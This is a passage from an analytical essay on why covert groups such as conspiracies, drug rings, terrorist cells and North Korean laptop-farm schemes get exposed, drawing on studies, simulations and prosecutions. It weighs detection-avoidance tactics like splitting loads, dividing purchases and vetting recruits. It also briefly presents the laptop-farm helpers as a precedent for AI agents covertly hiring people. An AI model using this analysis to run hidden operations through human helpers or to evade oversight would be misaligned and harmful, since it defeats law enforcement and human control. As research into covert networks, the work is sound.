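| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 1 in 244,000 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 1 in 238,000 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 1 in 4,100 |

Grimes chose the lowest rate to favor the conspirators. At that rate, keeping the chance of exposure below 5% limits a conspiracy to about 2,520 members over five years, 1,257 over ten years and 125 over a hundred. Doubling the time roughly halves the maximum size. At the FBI rate, the five-year limit would be about 42 members.

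This range is too wide to give a useful estimate for a drug ring or a terrorist cell. A group of 200 would have a 0.08% yearly chance of a leak at the PRISM rate, 4.8% at the FBI rate, and 86.6% if each member had a 1% chance of informing. At all three rates a larger group is more likely to leak, but the increase could be negligible or decisive.

### Errors in the formula

Grimes also applied his formula to groups that shrink as their members die. For these groups, the calculated chance that the secret had already come out fell over time, which is impossible. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader comment by nmrqip (2016) on the journal's website, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Five weeks after publication, Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the faulty equation with one that adds up the risk as it changes. His results for groups of constant size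 stayed the same. For a single event whose participants average 40 years old, the corrected limit is about 1,328 people over ten years, slightly above the limit for a constant group because some of the participants die.

The formula for constant groups has a different problem, which affects very large groups. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the formula never allows more than one leak a year on average, so by this formula even a million conspirators would need three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. A later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021), used weeks instead of years and found that a conspiracy of about 887,000 drug company employees would reach 95% in 45 weeks. With the same leak rate expressed in years, the formula gives about three years. The simpler calculation 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt) gives about 44 weeks in either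 unit. For groups of a few thousand or fewer, the choice of formula makes little difference.

### Who leaked, and who kept quiet?

A more serious objection, raised by Hagen (2022) in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, is that Grimes sampled only conspiracies that were exposed. If, for every programme like PRISM exposed within six years, nine others of the same size stayed secret, the chance of exposure would be 10% instead of 50%. The estimated leak rate would then fall to about a seventh of Grimes's figure.

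Hagen also objects that Grimes counted whole organisations as conspirators, which makes his leak rate per person too low. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 staff knew about PRISM, each of them was about a hundred times as likely to leak as Grimes calculated. Grimes acknowledged that using exposed cases might make his rate too high, but he expected his high headcounts to outweigh this. Nobody can check this, because it would require counting the secrets that never came out.

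Drawing on the philosopher M Dentith, Hagen argues that none of the three whistleblowers, Edward Snowden, Peter Buxtun and Frederic Whitehurst, was a conspirator. They learned of the wrongdoing through their jobs and objected to it. The estimated rate may therefore better reflect how often uninvolved employees expose a secret they come across than how often criminals betray their partners. Whitehurst also wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors at the FBI between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him, whereas the model assumes that one leak is enough to expose a conspiracy.

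Criminals also face different risks and rewards. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* cites the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" when its members lose little and gain a lot by defecting. The paper explains that, by this standard, a long-lived secret is suspicious only if someone had good reason to reveal it. A trafficker facing twenty years in prison may gain a great deal by informing, but he may also expect his former partners to kill him, and neither consideration has much to do with the number of members.

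### Do small drug operations last longer?

The best-known explanation of why criminal businesses stay small comes from the economist Peter Reuter's *Disorganized Crime* (1983), a study of illegal bookmaking, lotteries and loansharking in New York. Every employee is a possible witness, so an owner who hires more people, or tells them more, takes a greater risk. Illegal businesses also can't enforce contracts in court, and investors are wary of a firm whose assets police might seize. All of these pressures keep firms small, so their size alone doesn't show how much owners fear informants.

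Bouchard and Ouellet (2011), in *Is small beautiful?*, studied how long drug dealers lasted before arrest. They sampled 112 male prisoners who had dealt drugs in the three years before prison, and used a Cox model, which estimates how different characteristics raise or lower the risk of arrest at any given moment. The size of a dealer's organisation made no difference to how long he lasted. Dealers with larger core criminal networks lasted longer, and cocaine dealers faced a higher risk of arrest than cannabis dealers.

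This result is about the risk to individual dealers, so an organisation could still become more exposed as it grows. Suppose police have a 5% chance of catching each dealer in a given year, whatever the size of his group. On average, a group of 20 will then lose one member a year, while a group of five will lose one every four years.

If one arrest always led police to everyone else in the group, individuals in large groups would also be at greater risk. Each dealer's yearly chance of arrest would be 23% in a group of five and 64% in a group of 20. Bouchard and Ouellet's result suggests that arrests don't usually spread that far. However, their sample contains only dealers who went to prison, so it would miss any dealers whose organisations, large or small, kept them out of prison altogether. The benefit of a large core network is also uncertain, because a dealer who stays free for longer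 has more time to make contacts.

### Are larger terrorist plots easier to stop?

Gordon Woo, who models terrorism risk for insurers, argues that "too many terrorists spoil the plot" because each contact may give the security services a way into the plot. In *Comparative Risk Assessment of Terrorism and Natural Hazards* (2013), he put the chance that the authorities stop a plot at 26% for one person, 60% for three, 78% for five and 95% for ten. These figures almost exactly match what would result if each participant independently had a 26% chance of giving the plot away. They are a model's output, so they aren't evidence that larger plots fail more often.

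*Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016), from the University of Maryland's terrorism research consortium START, compares 504 plots in the United States from 1980 to 2015. For 475 of them, the researchers could count everyone who took part in the attack or its preparation.

| Participants | Chance of escaping interdiction in Woo's model | Share that at least partly succeeded in START's data |
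|---|---|---|
| One | 74% | 50% |
| Two or three | 40–54% | 61% |
| Four or more | 30% or less | 73% |

The data show the opposite trend to the one the model predicts. A study of 143 convicted attackers in England and Wales also seems to show an advantage for larger groups. *Lone terrorists the least effective at carrying out attacks, new study reveals* (Boyle, 2024) reports that people acting alone were the least effective.

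Neither comparison measures exposure alone. START counted a plot as unsuccessful if police stopped it, the bomb failed, or the plotters gave up. A lone plotter may go unnoticed and still fail because he can't build a working device. Larger groups could therefore be easier to discover and still succeed more often, because their extra skills make up for the greater risk.

START's data also combined different movements, including 126 plots by environmental extremists, 132 by the far right and 75 by Islamists. If environmentalists usually worked in groups and chose unguarded property, while lone attackers in other movements tried to kill people, larger groups would appear more successful even if size made no difference. The mixture could also hide an advantage of size. Nottingham Trent University (2024) reported that Islamists in England and Wales were more likely than right-wing extremists to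 attack in groups. If the same was true in America and the police watched Islamists more closely, larger groups would have faced more attention for reasons unrelated to their size.

Differences in ambition also complicate the comparison between large and small groups. PropertyCasualty360's *Lone wolf attacks pose biggest terror threat for western societies* (2011) argues that small cells have an advantage because ambitious plots need more people and are therefore easier to stop. A hijacking takes more people than a shooting, but it also takes more equipment, training and reconnaissance. To find the effect of size, a researcher would need to compare groups of different sizes attempting the same kind of attack.

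The records are also incomplete. *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism* examines jihadism in Europe and finds that results can change when foiled plots are added to data on completed attacks. It treats plot data as the more complete measure, despite its limits, but even a list of plots omits those that nobody discovered. A person who secretly abandons a plan may leave no record, whereas a group that gives up leaves several people who could later mention it. The missing cases would then make lone plotters look more successful than they were, so this gap is unlikely to explain START's result.

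### How often did somebody talk?

START (2017) counted 121 jihadist-linked plots against the American homeland since February 1993, 15 of which fully succeeded. It also recorded the main way the authorities foiled a plot.

| What mainly foiled the plot | Share |
|---|---|
| Surveillance | 36.2% |
| An informant | 28.7% |
| A tip from the community | 13.8% |
| Intervention in the field | 12.8% |
| A separate investigation | 4.2% |
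| A tip from the family | 3.2% |
| Other | 1.1% |

Informants and tips together account for nearly 46% of the foiled plots in START's breakdown. Tips may have contributed to others too, since a tip can prompt the police surveillance that later foils a plot. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, reached a compatible conclusion from 176 failed or thwarted plots against American targets. Police work and domestic intelligence collection stopped most of them, and imaginative analysis of scattered clues seldom did.

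But some informants were outsiders rather than members who turned against the others. In 2006 the authorities accused seven men in Miami of planning to attack the Sears Tower in Chicago. The men thought they had found a contact in al-Qaeda, but he was an FBI informant. Cases like this depend on the group's search for help, so even a small group could be caught the same way. START's figures combine plots of all sizes, so they can't show whether informants appear more often in large groups. They do show that people who talk are a major source of exposure, as firms seeking leniency were for cartels.

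### Growth and trust

The political scientists Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones argue in *Assessing the Dangers of Illicit Networks* (2008) that growth makes each new member riskier. A loosely organised group has no leader with the authority to settle disputes, so its members must rely on trust, which is easier to build in a small group of similar people. Such groups therefore recruit mostly friends and relatives, as Erickson also observed. In one sample of the Red Brigades, an Italian left-wing terrorist group, 70% of recruits already had a friend inside. At least 75% of the jihadists in another study had earlier ties of friendship or family.

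A growing group eventually runs out of trusted friends to recruit. Suppose its first ten members each have a 0.5% yearly chance of informing, and the next forty, who are less well known, each have a 2% chance. Adding those forty raises the yearly chance of at least one informant from 5% to 58%. If they had been as reliable as the first ten, it would have risen only to 22%, so most of the increase comes from whom the group recruited rather than how many.

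Fast growth can expose a group to informants even while it is still fairly small. In the 1970s, some Italian militant organisations let local leaders recruit whole groups of supporters without waiting for background checks. They gained many recruits, but the state infiltrated them widely. The Red Brigades responded by tightening control over recruitment. A group that took years to check the same number of recruits might have avoided much of the damage.

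Groups can also grow by allying with one another, which creates coordination problems. The militants who assassinated the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat in 1981 belonged to several groups that had agreed to work together only the year before. Some wanted a coup and others a popular uprising. To prevent leaks and dissent, the organisers told many local leaders about the assassination very late, some only hours beforehand. Those leaders were unprepared for the arrests that followed. More than 300 members went on trial, and the network broke up into rival groups.

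The Egyptian case shows a cost of keeping a secret in a larger organisation. Telling fewer members about the attack made a leak beforehand less likely, but left the others unable to protect themselves afterwards. The case does not show that the organisation's size caused the arrests, since killing a president would have brought a crackdown on a small group too.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones mainly criticise decentralised networks, not large ones. They report that left-wing terrorists in 1970s West Germany had clear leadership, met regularly and rarely betrayed one another under interrogation. Right-wing networks were scattered and loosely organised, and their captured members often informed. If organisation explains this difference, a large group with firm control could have fewer informants than a small group without it. Ideology or how hard the police pursued each movement could also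 explain it. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones chose prominent networks rather than a random sample of illicit groups, so their examples show how growth can cause trouble but not how often it does.

### When size protects a group

A large organisation can discourage informing. Once a lone burglar is in prison, a witness he threatened has little to fear from him, but a witness against a member of a 200-person organisation still has to worry about the other 199. Members may also stay silent because the organisation supports their families while they are in prison.

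If a group grows from 10 to 200 members, threats and support would have to cut each member's chance of informing from 1% to 0.05% to keep the overall risk the same. A smaller cut would slow the rise in risk without stopping it. Violence can also backfire. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones describe the Abu Nidal Organization, a Palestinian terrorist group that executed more than 150 of its members and 22 of its leaders during a power struggle in 1989. Fear on that scale may give members a reason to seek protection from the authorities.

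Bribery also becomes cheaper per member as a group grows. If a corrupt police commander charges €100,000 a year for protection, each member pays €10,000 in a group of 10 but €500 in a group of 200. However, the commander is one more person who knows about the group and might inform on it to save himself. Woo contrasts Western security services with Pakistan's, which he considers deeply compromised, and says the Pakistani authorities fail to stop most plots. His estimates for larger cells therefore apply only where the police are willing and able to catch them.

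A larger group can also replace its losses more easily. Five arrests would halve a group of 10 but remove only 2.5% of a group of 200. This makes the larger group more resilient, though not harder to discover. The Italian mafias, for example, have survived even though police have known of them for generations and many of their members have informed. In Grimes's model, the first leak ends the conspiracy. That may be right for a hoax, which fails once the public learns of it, but a criminal business can survive even when its existence is widely known.

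The long lives of some large organisations don't prove that size protected them. A group that survives for fifty years has had fifty years to recruit, so survival may have caused its growth. Historians are also more likely to miss small groups that disappear quickly. Comparing groups of different sizes from the year they began would help separate these explanations.

### More members, more ties or more activity?

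Growth usually adds both members and ties, which have different effects. The table below assumes that each person's chance of informing stays at 1% a year and that informants name everyone they deal with.

| | Chance that anyone informs in a year | Chance that someone names a given member |
|---|---|---|
| 10 members, 4 ties each | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| 10 members, everyone linked | 9.6% | 8.6% |
| 50 members, 4 ties each | 39.5% | 3.9% |
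| 50 members, everyone linked | 39.5% | 38.9% |

Adding members makes the authorities more likely to hear about the group, but it does not make an individual member more likely to be named unless that member also gains ties. This could explain why Bouchard and Ouellet found that organisation size had no effect on a dealer's survival, since a dealer in a large organisation may work with as few people as a dealer in a small one.

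The evidence on ties is mixed. In the electrical cartels that Baker and Faulkner studied, people with many direct contacts were more likely to be found guilty, but the drug dealers with larger core networks lasted longer. Contacts can testify against someone, but they can also warn him about the police or introduce him to safer partners. Both effects may be real, since the cartel study measured verdicts after prosecutors had gathered testimony, while the drug study measured the time before arrest.

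A third possibility, suggested by START's data, is that a group's activity exposes it more than its size does. The researchers counted known preparations such as meetings, purchases and thefts. Plots with no more than two of these succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 23.5% for those with more than ten. Success rates fell steadily as preparations increased, but rose with the number of participants.

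START suggests that several people can make preparations less noticeable by dividing them up. This would work only if police become suspicious when they see the same person do several things. Suppose a plot needs four purchases, police have a 20% chance of noticing each, and they investigate anyone they notice making two. A lone buyer then has an 18% chance of being investigated, while four people who each make one purchase have no chance. But if police investigated after noticing a single purchase, the risk of an investigation would be 59% whether one person or four did the buying.

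The count of preparations may be biased, because investigators examine foiled plots closely and may list acts that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Even so, START's figures fit the idea that frequent activity endangers a plot better than the idea that a large group does. More members mean more potential informants, but the available comparisons don't show that larger groups are generally caught sooner. The case against growth is stronger when a group recruits people it barely knows, links them closely to the other members or has to do more in public to keep them supplied.

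## How do networks change when police seize goods and arrest members?

Police watched the Caviar drug ring in Montreal from 1994 to 1996, seizing 11 shipments but arresting nobody until the end. Arrests therefore can't explain the changes in who talked to whom before then.

Morselli and Petit found that the network became less centralised under this pressure and that different people became important. The dataset notes for *Caviar* list 15 people in the first of 11 phases, 42 in the busiest and 41 in the last. The phase counts add up to 357, so each of the 110 participants appeared in only about three phases on average.

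Some of this change may come from tapping more phones, which can make the recorded network larger and less centralised even if nobody behaves differently.

Morselli and Petit also suggest that the ring's flexibility, which researchers usually treat as a sign of resilience, may have made its eventual collapse worse. This could happen if members looked for new partners after each seizure while police were still listening. The ring would replace what it had lost, but police would also learn about the new partners.

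### An arrest in the middle of an investigation

Police seldom keep gathering evidence on a network after they remove an important member. *Come at the king, you best not miss* (Berlusconi, 2021) describes an exception, Operation Cicala, an Italian investigation of a ring that brought cocaine and hashish from Spain. The ring relied on a trafficker identified as N3, whose transport company often carried the drugs in its trucks. He had the most ties and the highest betweenness.

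Two Italian anti-mafia offices were watching N3 but communicated badly. One had him arrested in June 2009, while the other kept monitoring the rest of the ring until July 2010, so Berlusconi could compare the network before and after the arrest.

| | 217 days before the arrest | First 197 days after | Next 197 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| People observed | 63 | 68 | 55 |
| Ties per person | 4.6 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
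| Density | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Most ties held by one person | 26 | 19 | 18 |
| Centralisation | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Clustering | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Drug consignments | 10 | 1 | 3 |

After the arrest, the network became sparser, less centralised and less clustered (fewer closed triangles). Berlusconi concludes that its members came to favour security over efficiency.

However, N3's absence alone accounts for more than half of the drop in ties per person. He held 26 of the 146 ties in the first period, and without him the other 62 people would have averaged 3.9 ties even if none of them had changed their behaviour. Only 27 of the original 63 people appear in the second period, alongside 41 newcomers, who may also have had fewer ties because they had just arrived.

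For each period, Berlusconi also fitted an exponential random graph model, the method Diviák used on the methanol case. Before the arrest, high-ranking members were more likely than low-ranking ones to have direct ties. Afterwards the difference was no longer statistically significant, which she reads as a sign that leaders had stepped back from daily work. But the estimate fell only from 0.51 to 0.40, with a standard error of about 0.2 in both periods, so the leaders may not have changed their behaviour.

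The evidence for caution is stronger in the last period, when members of the 'Ndrangheta had become much less likely to form ties and people were more often linked through chains of contacts. For example, one trafficker stopped speaking directly to some buyers in Calabria and sent his messages through another member there. Family ties strongly predicted who worked together in all three periods.

### What the members said on the telephone

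Long before the arrest, the ring's members suspected that police were listening. N3 told another member that "these phones are tapped". Members used code words, though not always well, as when one man pretending to talk about shoes complained that their "quality is only 70%".

Berlusconi found that neither these precautions nor the content of the conversations changed after the arrest. The number of calls did drop, even though police were tapping more and more lines. The arrest can't have started the drop, which began a month earlier, in May 2009. Police had already seized half of the consignments from the first period, which may have made members more careful. They may also have had less business to discuss.

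The ring's trade fell much further than its number of ties. Before the arrest, it organised a consignment about every 22 days. At that rate it would have organised nine in the next 197 days, but it organised only one. Caution probably contributed, since people who talk less arrange fewer deals. But the ring had also lost N3's trucks and its Romanian suppliers, and it would have struggled to replace them even if its members had talked freely. The ring eventually began moving drugs by car and organised three more consignments in 2010.

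Ties per person and centralisation also rose slightly in that last period, as trade recovered. Berlusconi contrasts the case with a drug network studied by Bright and Delaney, which police watched continually but never directly targeted. That network moved the other way, from security towards efficiency and higher profits. Both cases fit Diviák's suggestion that groups adjust the balance between efficiency and security as their sense of danger changes, instead of settling on one structure for their type of crime.

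The adjustment did not remove the core of the Cicala ring. *The Game is the Game* (Catlin, Berlusconi and Lloyd, 2025) reanalysed the data with a measure that counts a person's contacts and, with less weight, their contacts' contacts over time. A small group stayed central throughout the two years, while others mattered only briefly. The study also added random ties, to allow for conversations that police had missed, and checked how much the rankings changed.

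### Splitting up the goods

Traffickers can also respond to seizures by sending smaller shipments. According to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *European Drug Trends Monitor* (2026), the total weight of cocaine that Dutch customs seized at the Port of Rotterdam fell in 2024, while the number of seizures kept rising. Police and judicial sources interpret a similar pattern elsewhere as a deliberate move from shipments of several tonnes to loads below 100 kg, so that traffickers lose less in any one seizure.

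Suppose traffickers divide 1,000 kg into ten equal loads, and police have a 10% chance of seizing each load, whatever its size. The expected loss is still 100 kg, but the chance of losing everything falls from 10% to almost zero. However, the chance of losing at least one load rises from 10% to 65%, and any seizure may lead police to a courier or a buyer. Smaller loads therefore make the business less likely to lose all its goods, but they may give police more chances to discover its members.

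### Damage and recovery time

Researchers use agent-based models to study how the same ring would respond to different police tactics, which a case study can't show. Each simulated member follows set rules, and the researcher can repeat the same events under different conditions.

Duxbury and Haynie built such a model for *Criminal network security*. They used publicly available data on several criminal networks, some oriented towards profit and others towards security. They removed members according to different police strategies and let the remaining members form new ties, partly based on trust. They measured the immediate damage and how long each network took to recover. According to Manzi and Calderoni's summary, secure networks withstood damage better but were slower and less adaptable.

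A network's total loss after an arrest depends on how much its output falls and how long it takes to recover, and either can matter more. Suppose a secure network loses 10% of its output for a year, while an efficient one loses 40% for two months. The secure network loses 1.2 months' output in total and the efficient one only 0.8, although the efficient network's output fell further at first.

Manzi and Calderoni object that Duxbury and Haynie gave each network a fixed type and applied the same rules of disruption and recovery to all of them. The Cicala ring seems to have changed its priorities after losing N3, which a model with fixed types would not capture.

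### Why a network may not return when pressure lifts

Some networks may never recover, even after police ease off. *Criminal organizations exhibit hysteresis, resilience, and robustness by balancing security and efficiency* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2024) explains this with a model in which crime needs several people with different roles, such as a producer, a distributor and a manager.

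Everyone in the model repeatedly decides whether to take part. Taking part costs c, which includes the risk of arrest. It brings a benefit of 1, but only if the people approached for the other two roles also take part. If a share x of the people in each role take part, the expected gain is

x² − c

At a cost of 0.4, someone who expects 90% of the others to take part can expect to gain 0.81 − 0.4 = 0.41, while someone who expects only half to take part can expect to lose 0.15. Both widespread crime and its absence therefore sustain themselves.

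People in the model also make mistakes. When everyone can reach everyone else, the chance that a person chooses crime is

1/(1 + e^(−(x² − c)/ε))

where a larger ε means more mistakes. If ε is 0.1, an established criminal organisation survives until c reaches about 0.61. Once it has collapsed, however, crime doesn't return until c falls below about 0.17. At any cost between the two, the outcome depends on whether the organisation already exists. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. In an example given by van Elteren and colleagues, the collapse came at a cost of about 0.56.

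A wave of arrests can have the same lasting effect. When the cost of taking part is 0.4 and ε is 0.1, nearly everyone takes part in an established organisation, and it recovers as long as the share taking part stays above about 69%. If police removed 20% of the participants in each role, the organisation would return to its old size. If they removed 40%, it would disappear, and it would not return after the arrests stopped unless the cost of taking part fell below 0.17.

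Van Elteren and colleagues also simulated 150 people who could reach only some of the others. Organisations withstood higher costs when people had more ties, because more ties made it easier to find someone for each role. But the model gives a person with fifty ties the same cost as a person with five, which leaves out the risk that ties might expose people, so the result does not show that dense networks are safer. The model has also not yet been tested against real data.

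### Surviving repeated arrests

Manzi and Calderoni simulated a Naples trafficking organisation in more operational detail. The organisation starts with 44 members, who buy cocaine monthly, package and sell it daily, and settle the accounts weekly. Organisations that prioritise security wait for better conditions to buy and prefer partners they have worked with before. Those that prioritise efficiency take more risks, hold more stock and choose partners mainly for skill.

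Each month, police have a 10% chance of arresting one member of a secure organisation and a 90% chance of arresting one member of an efficient one. In the first set of simulations, every organisation also faces the same raid after two years. The table gives the share still operating after five years.

| Members arrested in the raid | Secure | Efficient |
|---|---|---|
| No raid | Under 50% | About 85% |
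| 10% | 16.5% | 49.1% |
| 20% | 15.2% | 36.0% |
| 40% | 14.9% | 19.2% |
| 60% | 12.4% | 10.4% |

In the simulations, more than half of the secure organisations failed even without a raid. About 97% of all collapses happened because the organisation couldn't make enough money to continue, though arrests had often caused the shortage. Secure organisations lost fewer members to routine arrests, but they bought drugs less often and had less income to get them through a bad month. Many of them may already have been close to running out of money, which could explain why a raid on 10% of their members did nearly as much damage as a raid on 60%.

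In the second set, Manzi and Calderoni assumed that police would also raid efficient organisations earlier, more often and more heavily. They planned an average of 2.5 raids per efficient organisation and one per secure organisation. With the lightest raids, about 26% of efficient organisations and 21% of secure ones survived. With the heaviest, about 3% of efficient organisations and 12–13% of secure ones survived.

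When raids took about 20% of members, efficient organisations did better than secure ones in the first set and worse in the second. The organisations ran their business by the same rules in both sets, so the reversal came entirely from the assumption about police attention. Early raids also did more damage than late ones to every type of organisation, so any organisation that police found later had an extra advantage.

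The results also depend on which organisations Manzi and Calderoni chose to compare. On their scale from 0 (maximum security) to 1 (maximum efficiency), the secure type sits at 0.4 and the efficient type at 0.8. When they tried more extreme settings, more than 95% of organisations at 0 and 0.2 collapsed under all conditions, while only about 20% at 1 collapsed, even under intensive policing. So the finding that security helps under heavy pressure holds for the types they compared but not across the whole scale.

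### Different rules for recovery

In other simulations, police action made networks more efficient, the opposite of what Berlusconi observed. Public Safety Canada's *Organized Crime* (2016) summarises a simulation of a network that included illegal cannabis growers. The simulation tested five methods of choosing whom to remove and three rules for how the network recovered. None of the five methods disrupted the network, and some made it more efficient. In *Structural resilience and recovery of a criminal network after disruption*, Diviák simulated removing members of a real street gang and found that the network became more compact as it recovered.

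Berlusconi suspects that earlier simulations made replacements too easy to find. A network that can choose from every available criminal can quickly fill a gap with someone well suited to the job, but the gap may stay open for months if members accept only people they trust. The Cicala ring completed only one import in the 197 days after N3's arrest, which suggests that he was hard to replace.

Simulation results also depend on the rule for deciding when an organisation has failed. Manzi and Calderoni count an organisation as failed when its money runs out, which suits a business that pays weekly wages and supports the families of imprisoned members. The Cicala ring imported drugs one consignment at a time, and buyers helped to pay for them, so it may have had fewer fixed costs. It could go for months with almost no trade and then start again, but a simulation based on the Naples organisation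 might have counted it as failed.

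## Why do contractors, buyers and intermediaries expose a network?

The Cicala ring could not simply resume trading after it lost N3's trucks and its Romanian suppliers, because it depended on outsiders. Nearly every covert network does to some extent. The 9/11 hijackers are at one extreme, since by Krebs's account they had very little contact with anyone outside the plot. A street drug dealer is at the other, because he makes no money unless strangers can find him, which means the police can find him too.

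Suppose a dealer sells to 200 new customers a year, and one in 1,000 people who approach him is an undercover officer. He has an 18% chance of selling to an officer within the year. If he sold only to people his existing customers vouched for, he would probably meet fewer officers, but he would also make fewer sales. A terrorist cell runs this risk only when it looks for help, as the seven men in Miami did when they mistook an FBI informant for a contact in al-Qaeda.

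Outsiders also owe a network less than its members do. A member who informs may lose his friends, his income or his life. Lawler and Bright's *Leaders’ strategies for risk management in criminal networks* describes a leader who managed risk partly by threatening members and their families. A supplier who deals with the network twice a year has less to lose, and may not know there is anyone to fear. Members usually choose him because he has a truck or a bank account, without spending years getting to know him. He may also keep records to pay tax or settle a dispute.

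### The people who deal with outsiders

Calderoni, in *Strategic positioning in mafia networks*, studied two 'Ndrangheta groups that brought cocaine from South America to Italy, one investigated in Operation Chalonero and the other in Operation Stupor Mundi. Excluding people with only one known contact, the first group had 61 people and the second had 73. Those he calls traffickers found cocaine abroad, arranged its transport and sold it in Italian cities, so they connected the group to outside suppliers and buyers.

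| | People | Average contacts | Arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalonero, traffickers | 9 | 12 | 6 (67%) |
| Chalonero, everyone else | 52 | 3 | 5 (10%) |
| Stupor Mundi, traffickers | 16 | 14 | 13 (81%) |
| Stupor Mundi, everyone else | 57 | 4 | 25 (44%) |

Traffickers also took part in eight to ten times as many recorded calls and meetings as the others. Calderoni cites Morselli's research on the Hells Angels in Quebec, where arrests were most common among people who had many contacts but seldom connected others. In the two 'Ndrangheta groups, however, the people who connected the most others also had the most contacts (the correlation was above 0.9), so brokers did not have the few contacts that might have kept them inconspicuous.

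The outsiders mostly avoided arrest. Police arrested 41 of the 42 people classed as members or bosses of the 'Ndrangheta, but only 8 of the 92 non-members. Prosecutors accused 49 of the non-members, so they had not overlooked this group. But the comparison is partly circular, because Calderoni took his classification from the same court orders that set out the case for the arrests.

An outsider can harm a network without being arrested or informing on anyone. *The Structure of Drug Trafficking Mafias* (2012), another study of the same two groups, quotes a telephone call between a Chalonero buyer and the group's best-connected trafficker. The buyer had lost money over a bounced cheque and wanted it back. He could not sue, so the two men argued, trading insults and threats while police listened.

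In the same study, the nine main buyers in Chalonero had only two ties among themselves out of a possible 36, while the eight main traffickers had 14 out of 28. A buyer who went to the police could probably have named a trafficker or two, but hardly any other buyers.

### Legitimate helpers

The Caviar ring's 28 professionals and business owners lacked the protection that the 'Ndrangheta's outsiders had. Morselli and Giguere's counts imply that prosecutors charged 21% of them, compared with 20% of the traffickers. One of those charged, an investor whose money was critical to the ring, received one of the more severe sentences. Two business owners who also contributed important funding had stayed further in the background.

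Morselli and Giguere say such people can be seen either as tools or victims of the criminals, or as partners who take part for their own benefit. The difference affects how much they can expose. A businessman who introduced traffickers to one another can describe much of the ring, far more than an accountant who handled one payment. Most of the 28 seem to have been closer to the accountant, though some may have been minor only in the prosecutors' case.

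### One telephone supplier, thousands of customers

Criminal groups that have never met can expose one another by using the same supplier. EncroChat sold phones for encrypted messaging, and many of its customers were criminals. In the spring of 2020, French and Dutch investigators got into the system and read messages for more than two months, until the company noticed and told its customers to throw their phones away. Europol, the European Union's police agency, reported in June 2023 that investigators had intercepted more than 115 million conversations among over 60,000 users. By then, police around the world had arrested 6,558 people, about one for every nine users.

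EncroChat exposed its customers because it carried their messages on equipment that police could reach. Nobody at the company had to inform on a customer, or even know what any customer was planning.

ANOM, a similar service, did begin with an informant. In 2018 the FBI shut down Phantom Secure, an earlier supplier of encrypted phones. A distributor developing a replacement then offered it to the FBI, hoping for a lighter sentence. The FBI secretly ran the service and received copies of its users' messages. The US Justice Department announced in June 2021 that ANOM had supplied more than 12,000 devices to over 300 criminal groups in more than 100 countries. The FBI had collected 27 million messages, and police had made about 800 arrests.

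ANOM's customers vetted newcomers, who generally had to know someone who already had a phone. This kept out strangers, but customers could not learn from it that the supplier was working for the FBI. ANOM also gained customers when law enforcement acted against its competitors. After American prosecutors charged the head of Sky Global, another phone company, in March 2021, ANOM's active users rose from about 3,000 to about 9,000.

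Suppose 300 groups each use a different supplier, and police have a 2% chance of getting into any given supplier in a year. Police will expose six groups a year on average. If all 300 use one supplier and the chance is still 2%, the average remains six, but police will expose all 300 groups in about one year in 50 and nobody in the other years. Each group's risk is the same in both cases. Sharing probably raises that risk, though, because police will put far more effort into a supplier with 300 criminal customers than into a supplier with one.

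### Workers who could not appear in person

North Korea earns money by placing IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies, which don't know whom they have hired. A US attorney quoted by the Justice Department in June 2025 said that the regime had trained and deployed thousands of these workers. They can work from China or Laos, but an American employer expects to send a laptop to an American address and pay an American bank account, so they need people in the United States. This makes them the closest human precedent for AI agents that hire people to do what the agents can't do in person.

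Assistant Attorney General John Eisenberg wrote that the schemes in which North Korean IT workers take remote jobs "would not be successful without U.S.-based facilitators" (Gerut, 2026, *North Korean IT workers are stealing remote jobs and raking in billions*). These helpers kept employers' laptops running in their homes, lent their identities, took drug tests for the workers or set up companies to receive the pay. Investigators call a home with many of these laptops a laptop farm.

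Kejia Wang of New Jersey managed at least five other helpers. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, the group kept hundreds of computers belonging to American companies and used the stolen identities of at least 80 people to get jobs at more than 100 companies. In April 2026 a judge sentenced Wang to nine years in prison and another helper, Zhenxing Wang, to almost eight.

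Other cases were smaller. The Justice Department announced in November 2025 that Audricus Phagnasay, Jason Salazar and Alexander Travis, who was then a serving soldier, had admitted lending their identities and hosting laptops. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* describes two more helpers, Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, who each received 18 months in prison in May 2026.

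| Helpers | Years active | Pay the workers earned | Paid to the helpers | Helpers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phagnasay, Salazar and Travis | 2019–2022 | $1.28 million | $59,000 | 5% |
| Knoot | 2022–2023 | $250,000 | $15,000 | 6% |
| Prince | 2020–2024 | $943,000 | $89,000 | 9% |
| Kejia Wang's group | 2021–2024 | $5 million | $696,000 | 14% |

The shares are approximate, and Prince's is probably too low, because the $943,000 covers a scheme in which prosecutors have also charged another American. The helpers still received a small part of the money and bore most of the legal risk. The eight people indicted with Zhenxing Wang in June 2025, all Chinese or Taiwanese nationals, were still at large when he was sentenced.

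### What did the helpers know?

Some participants knew a great deal. Kejia Wang travelled to China twice in 2023 to meet people involved in the scheme, including a former classmate who he knew was North Korean. The Justice Department says that Phagnasay, Salazar and Travis knew the workers were outside the United States, but it does not say that they knew which country the workers served.

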